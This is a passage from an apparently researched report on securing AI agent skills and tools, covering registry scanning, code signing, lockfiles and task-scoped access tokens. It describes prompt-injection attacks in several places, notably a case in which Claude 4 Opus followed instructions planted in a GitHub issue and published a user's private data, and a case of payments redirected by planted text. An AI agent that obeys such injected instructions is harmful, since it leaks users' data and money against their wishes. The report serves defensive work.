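If the same shares hold for all 4,130, the survey missed about 78 multi-session attacks and left about 3,849 skills with untested triggers. If all of those triggers are harmless, the survey found 157 of 235 malicious skills, a recall of 67%. If all of them are malicious, it found 157 of 4,084, or about 4%. Both figures also require that the 94,093 skills with no suspicious patterns were harmless.

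The true figure is probably closer to the higher one. If all the skills with untested triggers were malicious, about 95% of the original candidates would be malicious, and a simple pattern search would have been an excellent detector. That would contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that such patterns cannot separate attacks from ordinary software. Still, a minute without suspicious behaviour is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

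### When malicious skills are rare

As with email filters, a scanner that is accurate in tests can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner with SkillDetonate's benchmark results, 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, would flag about 155 of the malicious skills and about 2,000 harmless ones.

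| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |
| Total | 2,152 | 97,848 | 100,000 |

Only 155 of the 2,152 alarms, or about 7%, are correct. The scanner wrongly flags a small share of harmless skills, but harmless skills outnumber malicious ones 624 to 1.

The example combines a prevalence from one dataset with accuracy figures from another, and all of them are uncertain. The prevalence is a lower bound. In an April snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 (0.95%) as malicious. At that prevalence, about 32% of the alarms would be correct. The 2% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from three false alarms when SkillDetonate was tested on only 150 harmless examples. That result is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 6%. With 160 malicious skills, the share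 of correct alarms could therefore be between 3% and 24%.

Two groups have scanned whole registries and checked the resulting alarms by hand. Wang and colleagues' scanner, MalSkills, had a precision of 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. It raised 620 alarms across 150,108 skills from seven registries, and the researchers confirmed 400 (65%). Zhao and colleagues' scanner had a precision of 80% on its own balanced benchmark. It raised 2,473 alarms on ClawHub, of which 627 (25%) were correct.

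Precision fell in both cases, as expected, but by less than the benchmark results suggested. MalSkills had flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its benchmark. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the registries, but it raised 220. Zhao and colleagues' scanner also flagged a much smaller share of harmless skills on ClawHub than in its benchmark. This is probably because many skills in a registry do nothing that resembles an attack, while benchmarks contain a larger share of complicated ones. The 7% figure therefore illustrates the problem but does not predict how a particular scanner will perform.

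### What marketplaces run

ClawHub fingerprints a skill's files and checks VirusTotal's records for a match, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. If there is no match, or no earlier analysis by a language model, ClawHub uploads the files for a language model to analyse. Another directory, Skills.sh, uses audits from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, according to Wang and colleagues.

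ClawHub acts automatically on benign and malicious verdicts, but when it finds a skill suspicious, it warns the user and leaves the decision to them, though the user is often the person least able to investigate. Wang and colleagues had two security researchers independently examine each of their 620 alarms, and a third settled disagreements. Many of the false alarms involved skills that download and install other software, and judging those often required examining the downloaded program.

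At 15 minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need about 538 hours, or more than 13 full-time weeks, to review all 2,152 alarms in the example this way.

ClawHub's daily rescans can catch harmful updates and malware that nobody recognised at first, but scanning this often is more practical with fast methods. Guo and colleagues count more than 64,000 skills on ClawHub. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, so checking them all daily would require about 113 test environments running continuously. A pattern scanner that takes two seconds per skill could check them all on two machines. Ji and colleagues consider SkillDetonate's overhead acceptable for a single check before installation.

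Rescanning a skill's files does not catch a change to a web page that the skill links to, as in AIR's experiment. The copy on a user's computer can also change after installation. To catch this, Ji and colleagues suggest recording a fingerprint of the files during the scan and checking the files against it before each run. This would also block skills that legitimately update themselves.

### Mass campaigns and the "safe" label

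The best argument for scanning is that a few publishers produce most of the malicious skills. Two accounts had published 88% of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. The largest group in Liu and colleagues' survey consisted of 85 skills that shared 26 identical lines, so a single rule could have found them all. Copying one skill hundreds of times takes an attacker little effort, and even a basic scanner can remove that advantage by forcing the attacker to write something new each time.

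Of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, only 23 were still identifiable in ClawHub's registry by 15 July, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. The study does not establish how much of this was due to scanning, since marketplaces also remove skills after researchers or users report them.

Scanning has been less effective against the attacks that remain. Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that already had security checks. Many scanners are open source, so an attacker can test a skill against them before publishing it. The malicious skills that stay listed will tend to be those attackers have adapted to pass.

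A "safe" label on such a skill could do harm if it persuades users to install a skill they would otherwise have avoided. None of these studies measured whether labels have that effect. The label also conveys less than it seems to. In the example with 160 malicious skills out of 100,000, a marketplace that labelled every skill safe without scanning any would be right 99.84% of the time.

Ji and colleagues recommend treating static scanning as "hygiene" rather than as a reason to trust a skill. That seems right, since the same scanner can perform very differently from one test to the next. A marketplace can block what a static scanner flags with high confidence without certifying everything else as safe. For the rest, a better model is SkillSentry, which reports "no verified violation" when its tests find nothing and "unresolved" for behaviour it could not test.

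## Signing components and recording where they came from

After a reviewer approves a skill, someone could still alter or replace it before it reaches the user. Code signing detects both. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to the files, and the user's software checks it before installing them. Unlike a scanner, this check does not estimate whether the content looks malicious, so an attacker cannot get past it with better wording.

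### Signing a skill folder

Signing relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing even one character of the file gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The publisher creates signatures with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular publisher.

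For a skill folder, the process has four steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file and lists each file's path with its hash.
2. It signs the list with the private key.
3. The publisher releases the signature along with the folder.
4. At installation, the user's software hashes the files it received and compares them with the list. It then checks the signature on the list, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it already trusts.

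Suppose a skill summarises meetings, and its instructions tell the agent to ask the user before emailing a summary. An attacker breaks into the download site and changes that instruction so that the agent sends summaries without asking. The table uses invented hashes, shortened to eight characters.

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash at installation |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md (the instructions) | 7c41e09b | d2f86a35 |
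| scripts/summarise.py | 91be3d70 | 91be3d70 |

If an attacker changes the instructions, they no longer match the hash in the publisher's signed list, so verification fails. The attacker could put the new hash in the list, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the list, and the attacker cannot create a valid new one without the publisher's private key. The attacker could also sign the new list with a different key, but that works only if the user's software accepts signatures from anyone, so the software must be set to accept only the expected publisher's key.

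### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA publishes skills for its own software in a public GitHub repository and signs them in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and was designed for AI models, which, like skills, consist of many files that belong together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of file hashes with one signature over the whole list. The signature is detached, meaning that it sits in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the originals.

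According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers everything in the skill's directory except the signature file itself. Strict verification also fails if somebody has added a file since signing. This matters for attacks like TrojanPony, which relied on a malicious file beside a genuine signed program. If an attacker added such a file to a signed skill, every signed file would still match its hash, and only the strict check would detect the new file.

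NVIDIA's documentation recommends strict verification for production use, but the example commands in its announcement of the scheme include an option to ignore unsigned files. A developer who copies them gets the weaker check.

Users also need a genuine copy of NVIDIA's certificate, and the documentation tells them to download it from the same repository as the skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together, and a first-time user's check would succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the mismatch.

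NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts signing near the end of the release process. The developer first runs the company's scanner, SkillSpector, on the skill's complete folder, then fixes each high-risk finding or records a reason for accepting it. The developer also fills in a skill card, a document that names the owner and describes the skill's uses and risks. The developer signs the folder only after these steps. Any later edit breaks the signature, so a valid signature shows that the user has received exactly what the reviewers approved.

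The value of a signature depends on the review before it. A skill passes verification whether its reviewers found nothing, accepted a risk for a good reason or missed an attack. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that signing "does not prove a skill is safe", and it describes the whole scheme as an experiment.

### Short-lived certificates and public logs

Traditional signing requires a publisher to protect a private key for years. A thief who copies the key can sign anything in the publisher's name, and users may then doubt every file signed with it. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), most teams avoid this burden by not signing.

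Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign files without keeping a long-lived key. The publisher, or an automated build process, logs in through a provider such as GitHub or Google. A certificate authority called Fulcio checks the login and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to that identity. The publisher's software signs the files, records the signature in Rekor, a public log where entries can be added but not altered, and then discards the private key.

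The certificate has expired by the time a user installs the skill, but the log entry shows that the skill was signed while the certificate was still valid. A publisher can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make, which would be a sign that somebody had got into its account.

Almost anyone can open a GitHub or Google account and obtain one of these certificates, so a valid Sigstore signature offers little protection until the user's software compares the signer with an expected identity. Maruseac and colleagues therefore include the identity and the login provider in their verification command for Sigstore signatures. A company might accept only signatures made by a particular repository's build process.

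### Build provenance

A signature on a compiled program links it to a signer but does not show that it was built from the publisher's public source code. Build provenance provides that evidence in a signed record of the repository, the exact source version and the build process. It is most useful for MCP servers and other programs that users receive in compiled form, but adds less for a plain-text skill because the user already has the source.

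SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades such records. At build level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the steps a developer controls. A higher level makes the record harder to fake but doesn't show that the source code is harmless.

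Red Hat has combined provenance with Sigstore for agent cards, the documents that agents use to identify themselves to each other. Its developers work on Rossoctl, software that manages agents on a company's servers. Rossoctl already checked the identity of each running agent, but an attacker could break into the company's card storage and replace a card. The new card could redirect traffic or contain poisoned tool definitions, and the identity check would still succeed because the agent had not changed.

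The build process now signs each card through Sigstore and records the repository, source version and build process. When Rossoctl loads a signed card, it checks the signature, compares the signer with the expected repository and build process, and confirms that the log contains the signing event. A company can start in an audit mode that records failures without blocking anything.

Even when a company turns on enforcement, Rossoctl blocks only cards whose signature fails verification. It accepts unsigned cards so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can replace a card may therefore be able to avoid the check by supplying an unsigned one. Red Hat also notes that provenance cannot show whether an agent has the skills listed on its card. It describes the project as development work, not a supported product.

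### Pinning and lockfiles

A trusted publisher may later release a harmful version. Pinning a component means installing one exact version and keeping it until somebody decides to change it. A lockfile records the exact version of every component, usually with its hash, so software can reinstall the same set and detect any difference.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a command that installs skills and can pin them to a release tag or commit. A tag is a name, such as "v1.2.0", that a repository's owner can normally move to different content. A commit's identifier is computed from its content, so it always refers to the same files. Publishers can also make a release immutable so that even an administrator cannot alter it later. If an attacker takes over the repository, users who have pinned an immutable release keep the original version.

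The command also records where each skill came from and a hash of its source folder. It writes these details into the skill's instruction file, so they stay with the skill when someone copies it to another project. The details are ordinary text that anyone who can edit the skill can change, so they help an honest user track versions but don't prove where the skill came from.

Zenity Labs found cloned skills to which attackers later added malicious code. A user who had pinned the earlier version would not have received that code. Pinning does not protect a user whose first copy is already malicious, because the lockfile then preserves the malicious version.

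In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small lockfile system for the 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on one computer. A daily check takes about six seconds and lists any files that have changed. As one would expect from comparing hashes, it gave the right result in all ten of their tests. In one, they added a single line to a skill's instructions, and in another they edited a file without changing its size and faked the timestamp.

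The system only sends an alert, so an agent could use an altered skill for up to a day before the check runs, and longer if nobody reads the message. Checking before each use and blocking changed files would close that gap. After a change, the software blocks approval of the new version for 14 days unless someone gives a written reason. The delay gives others time to discover a malicious update, but it also holds back security fixes. Alfred and Bob point out that a person still has to read the change, because the hash cannot show whether it is safe.

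### Tool descriptions and remote servers

The same method works for an MCP server's tool descriptions. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design document for a security tool, describes storing separate hashes of a tool's description and its input format. The agent's software could have caught the rug pull in the WhatsApp demonstration by comparing these hashes with those of the approved version at every connection.

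A stored hash does not show who wrote the description, and the publisher has no way to withdraw it. Assay's developers therefore proposed also signing the tool's name, description and input format. By February 2026 they had implemented signing with a locally stored key but not with Sigstore. Other fields in the definition remain unsigned, which could matter if the agent's software passes them to the model. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the full definition and every message. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard.

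Neither method detects a remote server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description. Suppose a user approves a translation service. Months later, its operator begins to keep a copy of every document, or adds instructions for the agent to the end of each translation. The description hasn't changed, so its hash matches and its signature is still valid. If the server signs its messages, those signatures are valid too, because the messages come from that server. The user's software has no copy of the server's code to compare with an earlier version.

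Running the server locally from a pinned package solves this for the code, although a local server may still send data to a remote service. Another option is hardware attestation, in which a processor loads a program into protected memory and issues a signed measurement of it. The user's software then compares that measurement with the one for a reviewed version. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that attestation does not show that the program enforces the right policy. Researchers have also extracted the signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that costs less than $1,000. That attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator of a remote server may well have.

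### Which attacks signatures stop

| Attack | Does checking signatures stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a file on a download site | Yes | The file no longer matches the signed list |
| Publishing a skill under a known company's name | Yes, if the software requires that company's signature | The attacker cannot obtain the company's certificate |
| Adding a file to a signed folder | Only with strict verification | The original files still match |
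| Supplying an old signed version with a known flaw | No | The old signature is still valid |
| Publishing a malicious skill under one's own identity | No | The signature is genuine |
| Releasing a harmful update from a stolen account | Only if the account cannot sign | Signing may be automatic |
| Changing a web page that the skill tells the agent to follow | No | The page is outside the signed folder |

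Signatures could reduce impersonation. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found skills posing as Anthropic and OpenAI products that could run arbitrary code once installed. A user whose software required those companies' signatures would be safe from these skills. The TrojanPony skills are harder to stop this way, because a user who expects an improved copy from a new publisher has no reason to reject that publisher's signature.

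The people behind ClawHavoc could have signed all 335 of their skills. A signing requirement would have made it easier for a marketplace that caught one skill to find and remove any others signed under the same identity. But an attacker who can open many accounts can avoid this by signing under different identities.

If a project's build process signs every new version automatically, an attacker with a stolen access token, as in TrojanPony, can get a genuine signature and an accurate provenance record for a malicious version, but the token alone is not enough to sign it if the developer keeps the signing key on a separate device. Sigstore thus removes the risk of a stolen long-term key but makes the publisher's account security more important.

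The largest gap in signing skills is probably content outside the folder, because skills so often send the agent elsewhere for instructions. A signature on AIR's landing-page skill would have remained valid when the company changed the linked documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents and that its harmless payload only collected users' email addresses. AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Most of those links may be harmless references to documentation. A publisher can bring the linked text under the signature by copying it into the folder, but must then release a new version whenever the documentation changes.

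### Who requires signatures in late 2026

Signing is still optional or absent in most places where people get skills and MCP servers. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reported early in the year that OpenClaw's marketplace did not require skills to be signed before publication. ClawHub has since relied mainly on scanning. The May release notes for ClawHub's *0.18.0* (2026) list a new command for verifying a skill and retrieving its card, but they do not mention requiring publishers to sign their skills.

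GitHub recommends immutable releases but does not require them, and it warns that it does not verify the skills its command installs. The GitHub program that contains the command, however, has come with build provenance since version 2.50.0. Docker (2025), which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, announced in December 2025 that it had tied every server it builds to a specific commit.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the official registry requires publishers to prove they control a GitHub account or web domain before listing a server under it. This stops a stranger from publishing under a company's domain. However, the registry stores only descriptions and links, and leaves scanning to the services that host the packages and to other marketplaces. Its moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

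For most kinds of package, the registry also looks for a marker in the package that matches the server's listed name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires a file hash only for MCPB, a format for bundled servers. The registry does not check that hash and relies on the user's software to do so. Because the publisher supplies both the file and the hash, a match shows that the download is intact, not that it is safe. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers cannot edit a version's details after listing it. For a remote server, however, those details include only an address, and the operator can change the program behind it at any time.

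The protocol's developers have not decided whether to go further. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, from June, lists a draft proposal for checking a server's identity before an agent uses it. Open questions include how software should treat tools that change after approval and whether component integrity belongs in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard. The developers plan to release the next specification on 30 March 2027, so the specification itself is unlikely to require signatures before then.

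## Access tokens limited to one task

An agent built from signed, unaltered components can still misuse its user's login. That login often gives the agent all of the user's access to a service for the whole session, so anyone who misleads the agent can try to use any of that access. A capability-scoped token permits only named actions on a named resource, usually for a limited time or number of uses.

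### The GitHub leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak that a narrower credential would have prevented. The researchers used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Anthropic's Claude desktop app to a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, and the researchers opened one that contained instructions for an AI agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.

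Claude read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The MCP server worked correctly throughout. Like Hardy's compiler, it carried out requests that its permissions allowed, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone. The desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

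The task required only reading issues in one public repository. With a token limited to that, the agent could not have read the private repositories or opened the pull request. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for agents whose tasks vary. It suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own software can enforce. Either restriction would interfere with a task that needs two repositories, such as copying a bug fix from a private one to a public one, and a token that allowed this copying would also allow the leak.

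GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. Scanning could catch a leaked access key, but a salary has no distinctive format to look for.

### What a token contains and who checks it

The table shows a possible token for the GitHub task, with invented limits.

| Field | Example | Request that the service would refuse |
|---|---|---|
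| Holder | The user's coding agent | The same request from another program |
| Action | Read issues | Open a pull request |
| Resource | The public Pacman repository | Read a private repository |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | A request an hour later |
| Number of uses | 20 | The 21st request |

The issuer signs these fields. On every call, the service or a gateway in front of it verifies the signature and compares the request with the fields. As with code signing, persuasive wording can't change the result of these checks.

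Many access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which anyone with a copy can use. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose tying each token to a private key. The service sends a random string, and the agent's software signs it with the key to prove that the agent is the intended holder. A separate program keeps the key out of the model's context, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing it. A misled model could still have that program use the token for a request that the token permits.

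Users may also want to withdraw a token early. A service that checks tokens without contacting anyone cannot detect this, but contacting the issuer each time slows requests. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth accepting. Issuing tokens that expire quickly reduces the problem but does not remove it.

A one-use limit is hard to enforce when the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. If a bank makes a payment but its confirmation never arrives, the agent's software might try again or get a new token, and the user may pay twice. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that keeps the single use reserved while the outcome is uncertain. The system issues a replacement only after establishing that no payment took place and that the first request can no longer go through.

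### OAuth scopes in MCP

OAuth is the usual way to give a program access to an online account without sharing the password. The user approves the program's request at an authorization server, which issues an access token. The token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as "files:read".

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, applies OAuth to MCP servers that agents reach over the web. When an agent's software contacts a server without a token, the server rejects the request and should list the scopes it needs. The software should then ask for only those scopes. It must also name the server the token is for, and servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. The operator of a malicious server therefore can't use the token it receives to access the user's other MCP servers.

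Scopes are still a poor match for single tasks. A token with a "files:write" scope normally lets the agent write to any file the scope covers, including files unrelated to the user's request. Access also tends to grow during a session. When an agent needs a new scope, its software requests a token that combines the new scope with all the earlier ones, so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. An agent that starts by reading files and later has to write one ends up with a token for both.

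Authorization is also optional in MCP, and servers running on the user's own computer take their credentials from that computer's environment instead. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. The scan predates the current specification and doesn't show how many of those servers gave access to anything private.

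The July revision made it harder to confuse one authorization server with another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an agent's software must now check that the issuer named in a response is the one it expected, and it must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. They still affect a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

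### Macaroons and Biscuit tokens

With OAuth, only the authorization server can issue a narrower token. To give a helper part of its access, an agent must therefore request a new token from that server or hand over its own. Macaroons are tokens that the holder can narrow. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them at Google to replace the simple bearer tokens that web services use (*Macaroons*, 2014).

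A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose a storage service holds numbered chunks of data. It creates a token from an identifier and a root key that only it knows, and someone then adds two restrictions:

1. code₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)
2. code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "chunks 100 to 500")
3. code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "read only")

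The token consists of the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest code. A holder of code₁ can add "read only" without contacting the service, because code₁ is the key used to compute code₂. Somebody who receives only code₂ cannot remove that restriction, because they would need code₁ and cannot compute it from code₂.

When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from its root key and compares the result with the code in the token. It then checks that the request meets every restriction. An attacker who adds "chunks 1 to 1,000" gains no extra access, because the earlier limit of 100 to 500 still applies. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in or that a fraud check has approved the request.

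Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also forge one. This is a problem when several organisations need to check the same token, but not when a service checks its own. Macaroons also have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them.

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them but not forge them. In an example from Biscuit's documentation, a token allows its holder to read and write one file, read a second and write to a third. The holder then appends a block that accepts only requests to read the first file, so the new token cannot be used to write to that file or read the second. Removing the block would invalidate the signature. The added block increases the token from 249 to 385 bytes.

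Prakash built a delegation system for agents on Biscuit. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. This overhead is therefore unlikely to be the main reason to give agents broad credentials. Deciding what each token should permit is harder.

### Delegating part of a task

Let *P*(*t*) be the set of requests that a token *t* permits. A child token *c*, made from a parent token *p*, obeys the attenuation rule if

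*P*(*c*) ⊆ *P*(*p*)

which means that the child permits nothing that the parent does not. After several delegations, the last holder's authority is the intersection of all the permissions along the chain, as Kuri (2025), in *Vouchsafe*, puts it:

*P*(*t*₁) ∩ *P*(*t*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*t*ₙ)

If any token in the chain excludes a request, the intersection excludes it too. An agent in the middle of the chain therefore can't give its helper more access than the agent itself has, even if an attacker controls that agent completely.

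Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate delegation with a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 to reserve tickets. The table adds invented expiry times and limits on further delegation.

| | Coordinator's token | Flight agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Reserve flights, hotels and cars | Reserve flights |
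| Spending limit | $5,000 | $1,500 |
| Expires | 18:00 | 12:00 |
| Further delegations allowed | 2 | 0 |

Every entry in the second column is within the limit in the first, so the delegation is valid. Suppose the flight agent then reads a web page containing planted instructions and follows them. The service refuses if the agent tries to reserve a $3,000 ticket or a hotel room, but the token still permits it to reserve the wrong flight for $1,400. In the original example, these first tokens allow only reservations, and the coordinator issues payment tokens after the user has accepted the whole plan.

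The attenuation rule limits each chain but not the total across chains. If the coordinator gave four helpers $1,500 each, every delegation would obey the rule, but together the helpers could spend $6,000. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a shared record of spending, because the airline doesn't know what the hotel has charged.

### Seven checks before a payment

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each tool call that a model proposes. A program called the policy engine decides whether to issue the token, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool; neither uses a language model.

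The policy engine applies seven checks in order and refuses the token if any of them fails:

1. It has not already shut the agent out for suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, has support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the tool for the purpose that the model has declared.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
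6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

The researchers give an example policy for sending money. It requires the agent to declare that it is paying a bill or sending a payment, have a trust score of at least 0.8, and already hold a token for checking the balance. The resulting token allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

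The policy also protects the choice of recipient. Suppose a user names a landlord's account and asks the agent to pay the rent. While checking past transactions, the agent reads one whose description contains instructions to pay an attacker. The model may follow them and declare that it is paying a bill, which would pass the fourth check. But AgentCap records where the agent obtained each value. The attacker's account number appears only in the transaction's description, which the policy marks as untrusted, so the third check fails. The landlord's account number appears in the user's request, so a payment to that account can go ahead.

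The declared purpose offers little protection by itself, because a misled model can state a false one. Its main use is to stop the agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another.

Once the policy engine issues a token, the gateway checks its signature, expiry and remaining uses. It also checks that the token has not been revoked, that the right agent is presenting it and that its action and resource match the call. An agent can delegate a token to a helper within the same session, but the helper's token must cover the same action and resource. It cannot have more uses or a later expiry, and it must allow fewer further delegations. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

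The trust score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal or suspicious outcome reduces it by 30%. After two such events, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after three it loses all permissions. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the current score and 1. Under the example policy, a single refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An attacker who can provoke one forbidden request might therefore be able to stop legitimate payments.

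### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks of indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 versions of those tasks with attacks added. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, all with attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task despite the attack.

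| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Task completed without AgentCap | Task completed with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

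With no attack, AgentCap reduced completion of AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o (three of 97 tasks) and 7.2 points for GPT-5.4 (seven tasks). On InjecAgent, the reductions were 3.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 points for GPT-5.4. Each step in issuing or checking a token took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o into three groups. Some changed only the text of the agent's reply, which AgentCap does not check. The fake DeBank site would belong in this group, since it was designed to make agents recommend it, which required no tool call. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest supplied a false value through a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted.

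The policies presumably had the same gaps when the researchers tested GPT-5.4, so the result of zero seems to depend partly on the model, which made fewer of the harmful requests that the policies would have let through. A better attacker might find those gaps with GPT-5.4 too. The benchmarks used fixed attacks, and the researchers left tests with adaptive attackers to future work. They also ran each condition only once, so small differences in task completion may be due to chance.

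Preparing the policies took expertise. The researchers wrote one for each AgentDojo domain, using the descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and finalized it before the tests. They did not write rules to match particular attacks. But someone deploying a general office assistant will not have a list of everything its users will ask for, so a hand-written policy would probably block more legitimate work there than it did on the benchmark.

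Policies can also contain mistakes, so AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a second permission and another rule prohibited combining the two. Such checks can find contradictions and dangerous combinations of permissions, but the policy's author still has to decide which sources to trust.

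### Policies written by a model

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task, which avoids most of the manual work. The policy lists permitted tools and arguments, and ordinary software blocks every call that doesn't match. The model writes the first version from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, which may fool the model into proposing permission for that as well.

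Progent gives each proposed policy change to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the change only narrows the policy, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

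Someone must still recognise that posting to Slack is part of the task and forwarding the inbox is not. Progent can ask a person about each expansion of the agent's permissions, or it can reject or approve them all. Rejecting them all would leave Alice's list unfinished, and approving them all would remove the protection. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval, so a person would have few decisions to make, but any of those changes could be an attack.

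Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent's published software with GPT-4o on their own set of 949 attacked tasks and found that it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap. But the agent completed 59.64% of the attacked tasks with Progent, compared with 74.88% with AgentCap. Without attacks, the figures were 68.04% and 78.35%. They explain that Progent's model often permitted only the arguments it had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls.

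AgentCap's designers had studied the benchmark's tasks before writing their policies, while Progent's model had to write a new policy each time. Part of the difference between the two systems' results may therefore come from that preparation rather than from a better way of checking calls.

### The wrong value in a permitted call

AgentCap's example policy for payments checks the recipient but not the amount, so if a planted message persuades the agent to pay the right landlord ten times the rent, the payment still passes the check. The policy also limits each token to one payment but, as printed, sets no limit on the total. He and colleagues found that agents in scam conversations tended to judge each payment separately, and a policy that does the same would share that weakness.

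Much of the software that developers use to build agents does not check the argument values in tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent can use from deciding whether it may make a particular call. For example, a support agent might have access to a refund tool, but whether it may issue a particular refund should depend on the recipient and the amount.

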